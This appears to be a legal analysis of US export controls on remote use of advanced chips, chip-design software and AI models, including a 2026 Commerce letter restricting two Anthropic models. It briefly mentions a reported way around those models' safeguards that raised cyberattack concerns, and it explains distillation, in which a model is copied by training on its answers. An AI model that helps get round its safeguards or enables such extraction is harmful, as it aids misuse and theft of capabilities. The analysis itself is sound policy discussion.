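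Nvidia has reportedly told its cloud partners that at least 51 percent of their services must go to non-Chinese firms. A partner that complies would probably not count as running a data centre mainly for a Chinese company under section 744.23. It could still exceed the limit in section 744.24, because the remaining 49 percent of even a 2,000-chip H100 data centre is 980 chips.

### Controlling the chip instead of the login

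For chips that had been sent abroad or were about to be, BIS made the licence depend on what the chips would be used for. It therefore did not need to declare that a Chinese customer's login is an export. BIS's other end-use rules work the same way. The new element is that the prohibited use is providing a service to someone who never handles the chip.

This technique also explains the rule's largest gap, because a chip that an American company buys and installs in Virginia has never left the country. The National Law Review article concludes that section 744.24 does not apply to computing power rented from a data centre in the United States. A Chinese company could therefore respond to the rule by renting there, if a provider would accept it as a customer. Tan thinks Chinese firms have mostly preferred third countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home.

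### Does BIS have the authority?

Lawyers at WilmerHale doubt that BIS has authority for every part of the rule. They read it as regulating a service provided by foreign companies as well as the export of chips, contrary to the advice BIS gave cloud providers in 2009. In its announcement, BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which the lawyers take as a sign of disagreement within the government.

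BIS argues that the rule is a logical extension of the controls on selling chips to Chinese companies, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Six months before the rule, Tan also thought that BIS could restrict foreign cloud services by attaching conditions to chip exports. BIS's earlier support for the Remote Access Security Act is weak evidence that it lacked this power, because the bill would also cover data centres inside the United States, where BIS has few tools.

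The strength of BIS's legal case probably varies across the rule. The case is strong when a supplier ships chips knowing that a Chinese company will rent them, since there is an export and a known end use. It is less certain when an operator changes customers years after delivery. ECRA covers transfers to a new use or user within a foreign country, which supports BIS. But an operator could reply that the chips are still used to provide computing power for rent, and that the customer receives no item under BIS's own 2009 reasoning. The 90-day demand is the hardest to defend because, as WilmerHale observe, BIS does not identify the prohibition that a licence would lift.

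### Models trained on rented chips

Suppose a Shenzhen company trains a language model on 2,000 H100s in Osaka, and nobody has obtained a licence. The operator may have broken the EAR, and so may a supplier who knew of the plan. But section 744.24 does not control the resulting weights or stop the company from copying them to Shenzhen. National Law Review notes that when BIS removed the AI Diffusion Rule's control on weights, it also removed a companion provision for weights produced abroad. BIS can threaten the company's future access to chips, for example by adding it to the Entity List of restricted parties, but it cannot use section 744.24 to recover the model.

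A Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by hiring an intermediary. Greenberg Traurig explain that the control also applies when a data centre serves a customer from outside China who trains a model for a Chinese company, helps with the training or supplies the company with a model. It applies, for example, when an Indian developer rents 1,000 H100s in Osaka to train a model for a Shenzhen client. It is less clear whether a developer "supplies" a model by answering a Chinese company's prompts while keeping the weights. If it does, BIS already has some control over API access, but only where the model runs on covered chips in a foreign data centre and the computing power exceeds the threshold.

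### Chip-design software on rented machines

Section 744.24's effect on chip-design software depends mostly on the hardware the software runs on. Legal 500's list of the items the section covers includes software related to advanced chips. It omits 3D991 and also 3D006, which covers software used to design chips with an advanced type of transistor. Much design software runs on ordinary processors, which the rule does not cover. A Chinese firm can therefore rent thousands of those processors in Osaka and run a simulator on them without triggering section 744.24.

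But if the firm rents 800 H100s to speed up the simulation, the data centre would need to consider a licence, even if the firm never trained an AI model. The threshold depends on the computing power the customer can use, and BIS made an exception for recommender systems but none for engineering. If a software vendor rents the chips and sells only a finished design service, its Chinese customers have no direct access to the hardware, though they might still count as receiving computing power indirectly.

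BIS could apply the same technique to the software itself by requiring a licence to send a design program to a foreign server that will serve Chinese users. But this rule would be much easier to avoid than the chip rule. A large data centre takes years to build and needs land and electricity, whereas a vendor can move a program from Singapore to a server in Virginia in an afternoon and keep the same customers. BIS would then have no export to attach a condition to, just as it has none when a developer runs an AI model in the United States.

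## How present rules treat chip-design software

The licence a vendor needs to send chip-design software across a border depends first on how the software is classified. The regulations call such software electronic computer-aided design (ECAD), and BIS lists the tools under several entries according to the transistors, packages and manufacturing methods they serve. Some tools need a licence for every customer in China, while others need one for hardly any.

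### Tools for gate-all-around transistors

A transistor is a switch, and its gate turns the current on and off. In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate completely surrounds the channel that carries the current, so less current leaks when the switch is off. In the Federal Register (2022), BIS announced a control on tools for designing chips with these transistors and described the structure as key to the 3-nanometre generation and beyond. BIS expected faster, more efficient chips to benefit both commercial and military products, including defence satellites.

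The control, entry 3D006, took effect on 14 October 2022. It began as a joint decision of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinate their controls on weapons and dual-use goods.

3D006 covers only tools "specially designed" for developing chips with gate-all-around transistors. The tool must also be specially designed either to optimise power or timing, or to turn a description of a circuit's signals and logic into a finished layout, usually a GDSII file. These tools are controlled for national security and anti-terrorism reasons, and Export Compliance Daily (2022) confirmed that the licence requirement applies to China.

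BIS acknowledged that "specially designed" would be hard to apply. Design tools differ by capability rather than by the type of chip they are for, and the details needed to apply the term may be the vendor's secrets. According to Richardson and Aarne's *Holes In the Chip Design Software Export Controls*, the three large vendors publicly asked whether the entry covers a program that designs gate-all-around circuits but is identical to one for other circuits. The paper argues that this ambiguity let vendors adjust their tools and keep selling Chinese engineers similar versions without the gate-all-around functions.

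### The December 2024 entries

BIS extended its controls to more design tools in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). These controls took effect on 2 December, but exporters had until the end of the month to comply.

Entry 3D992 includes tools for combining several small chips (chiplets) in one package. A tool qualifies if it handles floor planning (deciding where each piece goes) and can also design or simulate the chips and the package together. The reasons for control are national security, regional stability and anti-terrorism. The June 2026 text of *§ 742.6 Regional stability* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated edition of the regulations, requires a licence for Macau and all Country Group D:5 countries but exempts deemed exports.

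Entry 3D993 includes tools for multipatterning, in which a factory prints one layer of a chip in several passes because its machines cannot print such fine detail in a single pass. BIS was concerned that this lets factories make advanced chips on older equipment. The same entry covers computational lithography software for the deep-ultraviolet machines that such factories use. This software predicts how a pattern will print and corrects the mask to compensate.

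BIS controls these tools less tightly than the packaging tools. The regional-stability control on 3D993 applies only to companies that BIS has marked with "Footnote 5" on the Entity List because it believes they support, or could support, China's efforts to make advanced chips. An unlisted Chinese design house can therefore buy a multipatterning tool without a licence, unless one of the end-use rules applies. BIS said it treats the related factory equipment similarly because that equipment has legitimate uses in making older kinds of chip.

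Several neighbouring entries matter less to designers. Entry 3D994 covers software for developing or producing certain factory equipment and has the same Footnote 5 limit. Entry 3D907 covers software that extracts layout data and requires a licence worldwide. Entry 3D001 covers software specially designed for developing the AI chips that BIS restricts, but a general-purpose design tool probably falls outside it.

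### The broad entries and the end-use rule

Much other design software falls under entry 3D991. According to the text reproduced by the marine insurer Standard Club, this entry covers, among other things, software specially designed to develop, produce or use the electronic devices in entry 3A991, which include many ordinary chips. The matching technology entry, 3E991, covers the know-how for the same activities. BIS controls 3D991 and 3E991 only for anti-terrorism reasons, and those controls do not require a licence for an ordinary customer in China.

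| Entry | Design software or technology it covers | Reasons for control | Licence for China under the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D006 | Tools specially designed for gate-all-around chips | National security, anti-terrorism | Yes |
| 3D992 | Tools for multi-chip packages | National security, regional stability, anti-terrorism | Yes |
| 3D993 | Tools for multipatterning and computational lithography | Regional stability, anti-terrorism | Only for Footnote 5 companies |
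| 3D991 | Tools specially designed for less sensitive electronics | Anti-terrorism | No |
| 3E991 | Technology for less sensitive electronics | Anti-terrorism | No |

An end-use rule, section 744.23, fills part of the gap. Lawyers from Covington explained it to vendors at a June 2026 webinar of the ESD Alliance (2026), the design-software trade group. An exporter needs a licence for any ECAD software subject to the EAR if it knows that someone will use the software to design an "advanced-node" chip that a factory in China, Macau or another D:5 country will produce. For processors, advanced-node means roughly the 16-nanometre generation or newer. An exporter also needs a licence for any Category 3 software if it knows that the software will help develop or produce chips at a factory in one of these places but does not know whether the factory makes advanced-node chips.

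Because the design rule depends on where the chip will be made, a Shanghai company might need software exported under a US license to design a phone processor for a factory in Shanghai, but not to design the same processor for a factory in Taiwan. Other rules may still apply to the Taiwanese order.

### Licence keys

The provision that gives a licence key the same classification as its software also dates from December 2024 and had no grace period. Until then, section 734.19 of the EAR had dealt only with "access information", such as passwords. BIS mentioned design tools as a reason for the new provision.

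A BIS licence to export a program normally covers the program's keys until the licence expires, but it does not cover upgrades. BIS did not change its policies on keys that switch on dormant features in a product the customer already uses.

The effect of withholding keys depends on how long the current ones last. Richardson and Aarne found conflicting accounts of Huawei's contracts for design software. One source put the usual term at one year, and another put it at three. A customer with a new three-year key could keep using the software long after BIS had cut off renewals.

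BIS also asked the public whether it should address "other types of keys and software access control mechanisms". This suggests that BIS did not think it had already dealt with every way of giving someone access to software, which supports the view that an ordinary account login is not a licence key.

### The letters of May 2025

Items classified under 3D991 and 3E991 did not need a licence for most Chinese customers, so BIS imposed one through is-informed letters. Cadence received its letter on 23 May 2025. According to Cadence's public filing, as summarised by Kirkland & Ellis, BIS had determined that shipments under the two classifications posed an unacceptable risk of military use or diversion in China. Synopsys reported new restrictions related to China, and Siemens EDA confirmed a similar approach from BIS.

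Customers lost access to downloads within days. A source at a Chinese chip-design company told Caixin that on 29 May they could no longer download Cadence's software or Siemens's Calibre (*Major Chip Design Software Firms Block China Downloads*, 2025). Synopsys's software was still accessible that day, when the company announced that it had received a letter too. Synopsys suspended its quarterly and full-year financial forecasts while it assessed the effect on its business.

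Copies already installed in China kept working, but without updates or patches. A few weeks without updates could matter to a company close to manufacturing an advanced chip. Design tools work with a process design kit, a package of data from the factory that describes its transistors and manufacturing rules. Richardson and Aarne estimate that factories update these kits about once a month on average and generally support only the latest version. A designer whose tools no longer receive updates could soon have trouble using the current kit.

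The interruption lasted about six weeks. BIS withdrew the letters in early July as part of a trade deal under which China was to ease its restrictions on rare earths, metals that many electronics manufacturers need. Kirkland & Ellis had said that the letters were consistent with an effort to gain leverage in those negotiations, and that an easing of tensions might end them. The risk of military diversion is unlikely to have risen and fallen so quickly. BIS may have thought the risk real but worth accepting in return for rare earths. Even so, the withdrawal weakens the argument that national security requires a licence for every Chinese user of ordinary design tools.

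As Cadence described it, the company's letter required a licence for exports, reexports and transfers of software and technology, and did not mention remote use. The letter therefore probably did not cover a Chinese engineer's session on an American server. It may have covered the files the engineer received from that session, because it also applied to 3E991 technology.

### The Cadence settlement

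Later in July, BIS penalised Cadence for much older sales to China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which was on the Entity List (*Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS*, 2025). BIS says NUDT develops supercomputers that support China's military modernisation and nuclear weapons programmes.

Cadence sold to China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) through the university's alias, Central South CAD Center. Between September 2015 and September 2020, it exported about $45.3 million of design hardware, software and technology to the centre. Cadence admitted that it committed 56 violations and that it knew or had reason to know that NUDT would be the end user. The warning signs were strong, because the centre shared staff with the university and some of the equipment Cadence had sold or lent to the centre was installed on the university's campus.

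Cadence froze sales to the centre more than three years after its first unlawful shipment. It then agreed to transfer the centre's contracts, and the products it had already supplied, to Phytium, another company linked to NUDT. This led to two more violations between about November 2020 and February 2021. Cadence admitted that employees of its Chinese subsidiary had knowingly transferred sensitive technology to listed parties.

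The $95 million penalty was about twice the value of the goods. A concurrent agreement with the Justice Department included another $45 million in forfeitures.

BIS could rely on an existing legal theory in this case because Cadence had exported products to NUDT, a listed university, and the false name did not change who received them. If NUDT had instead used Cadence's software on a server in California, BIS would have had to show either that the university received something controlled or that Cadence provided a service that the rule on US persons restricts.

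### A listed company logs in

All three large vendors offer some of their tools over the cloud, according to Richardson and Aarne. Suppose a Chinese chip designer on the Entity List opens an account with one of them and runs a simulator on a server in Virginia. The Entity List requires a licence for items going to the listed company. Under BIS's established reading, the simulator has not been sent to the company, so the login itself needs no licence. The lawyers at the ESD Alliance webinar generally agreed, advising that software as a service "does not inherently involve an export".

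The vendor would still struggle to serve this customer lawfully. If the designer has to install a small viewing program to use the service, the vendor needs a licence to send it, even if it is ordinary 3D991 software that an unlisted Chinese company could download without one. The vendor also needs a licence to send a patch, a licence-key file or an unpublished manual. A support engineer who explains how to solve a design problem may also be exporting technology.

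Whether the vendor needs a licence can also depend on which listed entity is using the software. If the user is NUDT and the vendor knows that the simulation is for a nuclear weapons computer, the rule on US persons could require a licence for the service even if no item moves. A listed maker of consumer electronics would not raise the same issue.

A vendor must also be careful with customers that design chips for advanced Chinese factories. Since October 2022, BIS has restricted the support that US persons may give to developing or producing certain chips in China. The restriction mainly covers supplying items, arranging for others to supply them, and servicing equipment, so remote simulation does not clearly fall under it. But a vendor that knows it is helping such a factory would be unwise to rely on that ambiguity without legal advice.

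Lawyers' general statements about services can sound inconsistent. Kirkland & Ellis wrote that the 2025 letters prohibited updates, patches "and other services" for software installed in China, while the ESD Alliance's slides start from the position that providing software as a service is not in itself an export. The two statements are consistent if Kirkland & Ellis meant services that deliver software or technical information to the customer. If the firm meant all services, its reading goes further than the letter's terms as Cadence disclosed them.

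### A reseller hosts the tool abroad

If an American vendor sends a 3D992 packaging tool to a cloud reseller in Singapore, and the reseller sells access to a company in Shenzhen, the vendor has exported the tool to Singapore. The 3D992 entry does not require a licence for that export because Singapore is not in Country Group D:5, though it would require one for a download to Shenzhen. BIS's 2014 letter suggests that the Shenzhen company does not reexport the tool by logging in to a lawfully exported copy.

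The end-use rule, Section 744.23, can change this result. If the vendor knows that the Shenzhen company will use the tool to design an advanced-node chip for a Chinese factory, the vendor appears to need a licence for the original export to Singapore. The rule depends on what the software will be used for, so it can apply even if the designer never holds a copy. This rule is the closest present law comes to controlling remote use of design software.

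The outcome is less clear if the vendor knows only that the customer is on the Entity List. The reseller would argue that it is the end user, because it received the software and keeps it. BIS could answer that the listed company is the one using the tool. BIS has already made a similar argument about chips, reading "for an entity" to include a data centre's main remote customer. But the regulations describe an end user as someone who both receives and ultimately uses an item, which favours the reseller.

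The same dispute arises if the reseller finds its Chinese customer a year after the software arrived. An in-country transfer requires a new end use or end user, so BIS does not count moving a machine from a warehouse to the factory that was always meant to use it. BIS takes a broader view in its rule on remote access to advanced chips, where a data centre's later decision to serve Chinese customers counts as a change of use. That rule does not extend this treatment to 3D992 software, but BIS could try the same reasoning.

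Software keys make it easier to judge whether some remote-access arrangements involve an export. Suppose a Shenzhen company uses a 3D992 chip-design tool on a server rented from a Singapore reseller. If the vendor gives the reseller a key and the reseller keeps it on its server, the key has gone only to Singapore. If the vendor or the reseller sends the Shenzhen company its own key, that is clearly an export, and the key needs the same licence as the tool even though the software stays in Singapore.

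### The finished layout file

Designers who use a hosted tool eventually want to download the design files they create. The ESD Alliance slides give design files as an example of technology and warn that creating technology with a hosted product "may be controlled". A file is classified by what it describes, so it can need a licence when the tool did not, or the reverse.

Suppose the Shenzhen company uses a server in Virginia to lay out a simple controller for washing machines. If the chip falls under 3A991, the layout is 3E991 technology. Sending it back to a Chinese customer normally needs no licence, but probably does if the customer is on the Entity List. During the six weeks the 2025 letters were in force, a vendor that counted as the exporter would have needed a licence to send the same file to any customer in China.

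If the company instead lays out an AI chip powerful enough for BIS's restrictions, the file is likely to fall under 3E001, which requires a licence for China. Under the eCFR text, the rule also requires a licence to send technology for producing such chips from China to many other countries, if a Chinese-headquartered company developed it and it is the "direct product" of software subject to the EAR. This should apply whether the software was hosted or installed, since the wording depends on which software produced the design. The provision exempts files going to certain close US partners, but BIS has a separate end-use control aimed at Chinese companies that send AI-chip designs to factories in third countries.

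Gate-all-around designs produce the opposite mismatch. BIS controls the manufacturing know-how for these transistors under entry 3E905, but a note to the entry excludes layout files in GDSII format. A vendor may therefore need a licence to send design software controlled under entry 3D006 to Shenzhen, but not need one under 3E905 to send the layout that the software produces. The layout would still need a licence if the chip were a restricted AI chip.

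It is unsettled who exports the file from Virginia. A vendor can rely on a 2009 letter in which BIS found that a cloud provider was not ordinarily the exporter of data its customers produced. It can also argue that the customer wrote the circuit description and owns the design. But besides storing the customer's work, a layout program places and wires the gates, and it may insert ready-made circuit blocks that belong to the vendor or the factory. The case for treating the vendor as the exporter is strongest for those blocks, because the customer did not supply them.

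Moving the server to Singapore usually makes compliance easier for the vendor. A chip layout that a Chinese company creates there for a washing machine has never been in the United States, so it is subject to the EAR only if it contains enough controlled US technology or falls under one of the special rules on foreign-made products.

### The factory's design kit

To prepare a chip for a Taiwanese factory, the Shenzhen company needs the factory's design kit as well as the vendor's tools, so the server also holds a third party's information. BIS has said that 3D006 covers a qualifying tool whether or not the exporter supplies a kit with it. That statement does not settle how the kit itself is classified, and the kit may contain both software and technology.

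If the factory uploads its kit to the server in Virginia, the kit becomes subject to the EAR because it is in the United States. If the Shenzhen engineers download it, someone has exported it to China, and its contents determine whether that export needs a licence. It is also fairly clear that the engineers have received technology if they can open the kit on screen and read the transistor specifications, even without a copy of the file.

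The law is less clear when the engineers could open the folder containing the kit but have not. The ESD Alliance slides advise that allowing someone abroad to reach controlled technology through an online database or shared drive is an export. BIS's 2016 rule, however, says that theoretical or potential access is not a release. BIS's explanation carries more weight as a statement of the law, but the slides' advice is safer for a compliance department, which may be unable to prove that a user did not open a file.

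A vendor can avoid much of this difficulty by encrypting the kit so that only the design tool can read it. The tool checks the layout against the factory's rules and reports errors without showing the engineers the specifications. This should not release the whole kit, though a detailed error report might reveal a particular rule.

If the factory sends the kit directly from Taiwan to a server in Singapore, the kit may not be subject to the EAR. The design tool on the same server still is, because it is of US origin.

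## How present rules treat AI models

The Commerce Control List has several entries for chip-design software and none for AI models. BIS created an entry for model weights in January 2025, stopped enforcing it before exporters had to comply, and deleted it in November 2026. In June 2026, the Commerce Department went beyond weights and told one company that foreign nationals could not use two of its models without a licence. The order lasted 18 days and was the first in which the department treated sending prompts to a model as an export.

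### What entry 4E091 covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added model weights to the Commerce Control List under entry 4E091 in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS chose weights because they are the hardest part of a model to obtain. Producing a leading model's weights takes thousands of advanced chips and several months.

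The entry applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, or single arithmetic steps. Performing that many would take 10,000 H100s about 58 days at their peak 8-bit speed, and longer in practice because real training runs reach only part of that peak. BIS used the amount of computation as a stand-in for capability because research had linked the two, and it was willing to consider better measures later. The total included computation for fine-tuning but not for collecting the training data.

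Exporters would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country. BIS planned to refuse most applications, except those for 18 allies and partners such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Companies headquartered in those countries or the United States could have used a licence exception. They could have kept weights in other countries, except Macau and those in Country Group D:5, if the data centre met strict security standards. BIS also claimed jurisdiction over weights that foreign companies produced abroad on chips subject to the EAR.

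Published weights needed no licence. BIS thought that small research groups and businesses benefited considerably from open models, and it knew of no open model above the threshold. A developer could also train a published model further without coming under the control, as long as the extra training used no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of a benchmark figure, whichever was higher.

The entry also excluded closed models weaker than the best published one. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a model weaker than one they could download. If matching the leading open-weight model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a developer could have exported without a licence a closed model that took 2 × 10^26, twice the entry's nominal threshold. The control would have loosened whenever anyone, in any country, published a stronger model.

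In January 2025, BIS did not restrict API access to AI models. It explained that controlling where companies stored the weights would still let people around the world use even the most advanced models through apps and APIs. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the regulatory text, includes the conditions for approved foreign data centres. These permitted API access, which BIS would have prohibited only if it imposed equivalent restrictions on computing in the United States. The data centres had to secure their APIs against attempts to extract the weights.

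### From non-enforcement to repeal

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Days earlier, Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who heads BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). Despite that title, BIS had not yet rescinded the rule, and its text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months.

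Pillsbury reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the announcement at Senator Elizabeth Warren's request. The office concluded that the instruction not to enforce was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress. BIS had not done so. The finding did not put the control back into effect, and Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) still described the control as unenforced.

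The November 2026 rule ended the uncertainty by removing entry 4E091, the provision on foreign-made weights and the related licence exception, according to Holland & Knight. Law firms' accounts of the rule describe no replacement.

### How to classify closed weights today

The weights of a closed American model are still subject to the EAR, because they are in the United States or come from there. Without 4E091, the exporter has to look for another entry that describes them, such as one for technology required to develop a particular controlled item. A general-purpose model is not tied to any such item, so its weights probably fall into EAR99, the category for items subject to the EAR that the control list does not name. BIS does not appear to have published a classification that settles this.

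If EAR99 is the correct classification, an American developer could sell the weights of its best model to an ordinary commercial company in Shanghai without a licence, provided that it knew of no prohibited use or user, although it would need a licence to sell the same company a single H100. The weights currently stay in the United States more because the developer wants to keep its most valuable asset secret than because of the control list. The end-use rules would still stop a sale to Chinese military intelligence, and BIS could send the developer an is-informed letter as soon as it heard of a planned sale.

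It is also unclear whether weights are software or technology. BIS described AI models as "software programs" in the same rule that listed weights under an entry marked E, the letter for technology. The difference matters inside the United States because giving a Chinese engineer in a California laboratory access to weights is a deemed export if they are technology, but probably not if they are software in object code. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, law professor Rozenshtein (2026) calls weights the technology item itself, and the Harvard Law Review essay also leans that way. While weights are EAR99, the engineer normally needs no licence on either view, but under any new control the classification could decide who may work at an American AI company. BIS avoided the problem in 2025 by exempting people employed by companies with headquarters in the United States or the 18 partner countries.

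### The letter of 12 June

Commerce included no such exemption when it first restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 12 June about its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had launched them three days earlier, according to HEAL Security (2026). Commerce acted after another company reported a way around the models' safeguards, which officials feared would help foreign users with cyberattacks.

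News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reproduces part of the letter. Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for "an individually-validated license" before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the two models, including deemed exports, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The requirement applied to foreign nationals everywhere, so it covered a bank in London, a Canadian programmer in Seattle on a work visa and Anthropic's own foreign researchers. Lawful permanent residents of the United States could still use the models.

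Within hours of receiving the letter, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality.

Commerce and Anthropic then negotiated daily. In a second letter, sent on 26 June, Lutnick found that there were now "appropriate safeguards" for certain trusted partners to access Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. He waived the licence requirement for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Lutnick kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list of partners "at any time". On 30 June Anthropic announced that the export controls on both models had ended.

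### Did the letter cover API access at all?

Taken literally, Lutnick's wording required a licence to export the two models but did not settle what counts as exporting them. Anthropic could have cited BIS's 2014 letter about hosted applications to argue that it needed no licence to answer foreign customers' prompts as long as the weights stayed on its servers. But it had little reason to test this argument, because it risked criminal penalties if the argument failed.

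The second letter makes the narrow reading hard to defend. Lutnick wrote that he was permitting partners to "access" Mythos 5 by waiving the licence requirement for exporting it, so he evidently thought access was a kind of export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) interprets the first letter the same way and describes two of its claims as novel: that a whole AI model is an item under the EAR, and that giving someone access to it is an export, reexport or transfer.

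### The two legal grounds

Lutnick cited section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS notify a company that it needs a licence for specified transactions because they pose an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown acknowledges that the models' reported ability to find and exploit software flaws gave BIS some factual basis for seeing such a risk. But Lutnick did not identify the military-intelligence use he had in mind, and the rule's list of countries does not include Canada or the United Kingdom. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that these notices, known as is-informed letters, have usually concerned specific counterparties when applied to chips.

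Anthropic did not know who its users were, so a Chinese intelligence officer could open an account as a Canadian. Commerce could cite this risk to defend the worldwide scope, but the officer could just as easily pose as an American, and Lutnick placed no restriction on Americans.

The other ground was section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. This provision suits a new kind of AI model better than a rule about military intelligence does, and Commerce can use it by informing a single person that a licence is required. But the interim controls are for technologies identified through an interagency process that section 4817 also establishes, which includes public notice and comment. Kessler later told Congress that the June letter had not gone through interagency review. Unless officials had already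 identified models of this kind as an emerging technology, Commerce appears to have skipped the identification process.

Even a flawless identification of a technology would not have made API access to it an export. Section 4817(b)(1) authorises controls on the "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of a technology, and section 744.22(b) has the same limit. Neither section changes what counts as an export, so Commerce still needed a reason to treat a prompt and its answer as one.

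### Does a user receive the model?

The simplest theory is that when Anthropic lets someone use a model, it releases the model to that person. HEAL Security's summary of the letter lists sending the model out of the United States, moving it between or within foreign countries, and releasing it to a foreign person in the United States.

None of these covers a user in London typing a question to an Anthropic model. Anthropic's servers compute an answer and send back text. The model is not sent to London, and the user does not see its weights or source code. A release has to reveal technology or source code, and an answer about contract law, for example, reveals neither. BIS took this view of hosted software in letters from 2009 and 2014. Mayer Brown points out that both are still on the BIS website.

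Calling the model "technology" poses another problem. ECRA defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and the EAR use the narrower word "required". Lutnick did not name any item that Fable or Mythos was required for. The EAR definition lists "models" among the forms of technology, but the word has been there since at least 1996, so its drafters cannot have had chatbots in mind.

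Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, puts the government's case more broadly: export controls have long covered intangible technology and software, and they exist to govern dual-use capabilities like frontier models. That is a good argument for giving BIS power over such models, but it does not show that a user receives the model.

The deemed-export theory applies better to some of Anthropic's own staff. A foreign researcher who opens the weight files has received the weights themselves, so Commerce could reasonably call this a deemed export if the weights are technology. Rozenshtein warns that a control on these researchers might exclude some of the people best placed to repair the safeguards. The control would also not cover ordinary users, who never receive the files.

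### Copying a model through its answers

Commerce could argue instead that access amounts to release because a user can copy the model through its answers. The user does this by distillation, sending the model a very large number of questions and training another model on the replies. The Harvard Law Review essay predicts that the government will make this argument, and Anthropic has helped the government's case by complaining that Chinese laboratories have extracted its models' capabilities this way.

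BIS wrote in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. Nearly every subscriber could in theory use a chatbot's answers to train a rival model, a practice called distillation, but almost none do. The treatment of object code supports the same conclusion. If running a compiled program in California is not a release just because the user could reverse-engineer it, asking a chatbot a question should not be a release just because the user could distill the model.

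This comparison is less complete for users abroad, because sending object code to another country is an export, while a remote user of Fable receives none of the model's object code.

The theory that a model's answers can release the model is strongest against a laboratory that runs a distillation campaign. Suppose a company in Hangzhou sends ten million carefully chosen prompts to an Anthropic model and trains its own model on the answers. The harm to the United States may be similar to the harm from a leak, but the company has produced new weights that imitate some of the original model's behaviour, without learning the original weights or how Anthropic obtained them. A court would have to stretch the word "reveal" to call this a release of the model. If it did, the ruling would support a control on bulk extraction, which is much narrower than requiring a licence before any foreign user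 can ask a question.

### Answers as controlled technology

Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument. A model's answer may itself be technology if it is information necessary for developing or using something that the EAR control. The government then doesn't need to show that the model was transferred, because the developer has plainly sent the answer.

If an engineer in Shanghai asks an American model how to manufacture a gate-all-around transistor, and the answer contains unpublished know-how of the kind in entry 3E905, the developer has exported controlled technology to China. The definition of an export makes no exception for text generated by a model. If the answer only summarises public textbooks, the information is outside the EAR. An answer to an unrelated question from the same engineer, such as one about train times, would not be controlled technology either.

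This reading is consistent with BIS's 2014 letter, which did not rule out that a hosted application could export technology. It also makes it harder for the developer than for a chip-design vendor to argue that the customer is the exporter, because the know-how in this answer comes from the model, whereas a layout file starts from the customer's own circuit description.

Treating a model's answers as controlled technology would cover few of them. Under the EAR, technology is "required" only if it is peculiarly responsible for an item's controlled characteristics, which excludes most general engineering advice. Lutnick named two models but did not specify any category of answer. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that answers nobody has requested yet are at most potentially available to a user, so banning access in advance again conflicts with BIS's 2016 statement.

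Commerce would have to defend the blanket ban as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought its legality could depend on whether that was true. The two sides disagreed on this point, and Anthropic maintained that the tester had found only minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Even if the filters were poor, that argument supports an order to block or license certain answers far better than an order to stop answering foreigners altogether.

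### Publication and informational materials

The EAR exclude published software, and the Harvard Law Review essay describes this as a plausible basis for exempting Fable, since the public could use it widely. The argument is weaker than it looks because Anthropic's customers, like those of other hosted software, could not obtain a copy to pass on. BIS made the same distinction in 4E091, which treated a model as closed if its weights were unpublished, however many people had accounts. The exclusion does apply to open-weight models and to answers that contain only public information.

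A related objection comes from sanctions law. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) gives the President wide power over foreign transactions in an emergency, but its Berman Amendment bars the President from using that power to restrict "informational materials", such as books and films. A chatbot's answers, and arguably the model itself, look like informational materials.

The first obstacle is that Lutnick relied on ECRA, which contains no such amendment. A challenger's one counterargument is that the authority citation for Part 734 of the EAR, as AGORA reproduces it, lists IEEPA beside ECRA, but a court would probably look first to the statute Commerce invoked. Timing may be another obstacle, because the Treasury's exception is for materials that already exist, and a model generates its answer after the customer asks. That answer therefore fits the exception less easily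 than a published novel does.

The amendment's protection for informational materials would matter more if the government used IEEPA to control access, because any order under that statute would be subject to it. IEEPA might otherwise seem a better basis, since the Treasury's limits on cloud services to Russia rest on it. The Harvard Law Review essay also considers a 2019 executive order on information and communications technology, but that order was designed for risky imports.

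### The free-speech objection

These exclusions rest on a constitutional argument. The First Amendment protects receiving information as well as publishing it, and requiring a government licence before communicating is the kind of restriction that American courts distrust most. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a federal appeals court held in 1999 that the export rules on encryption source code were an unlawful restraint on speech. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding precedent.

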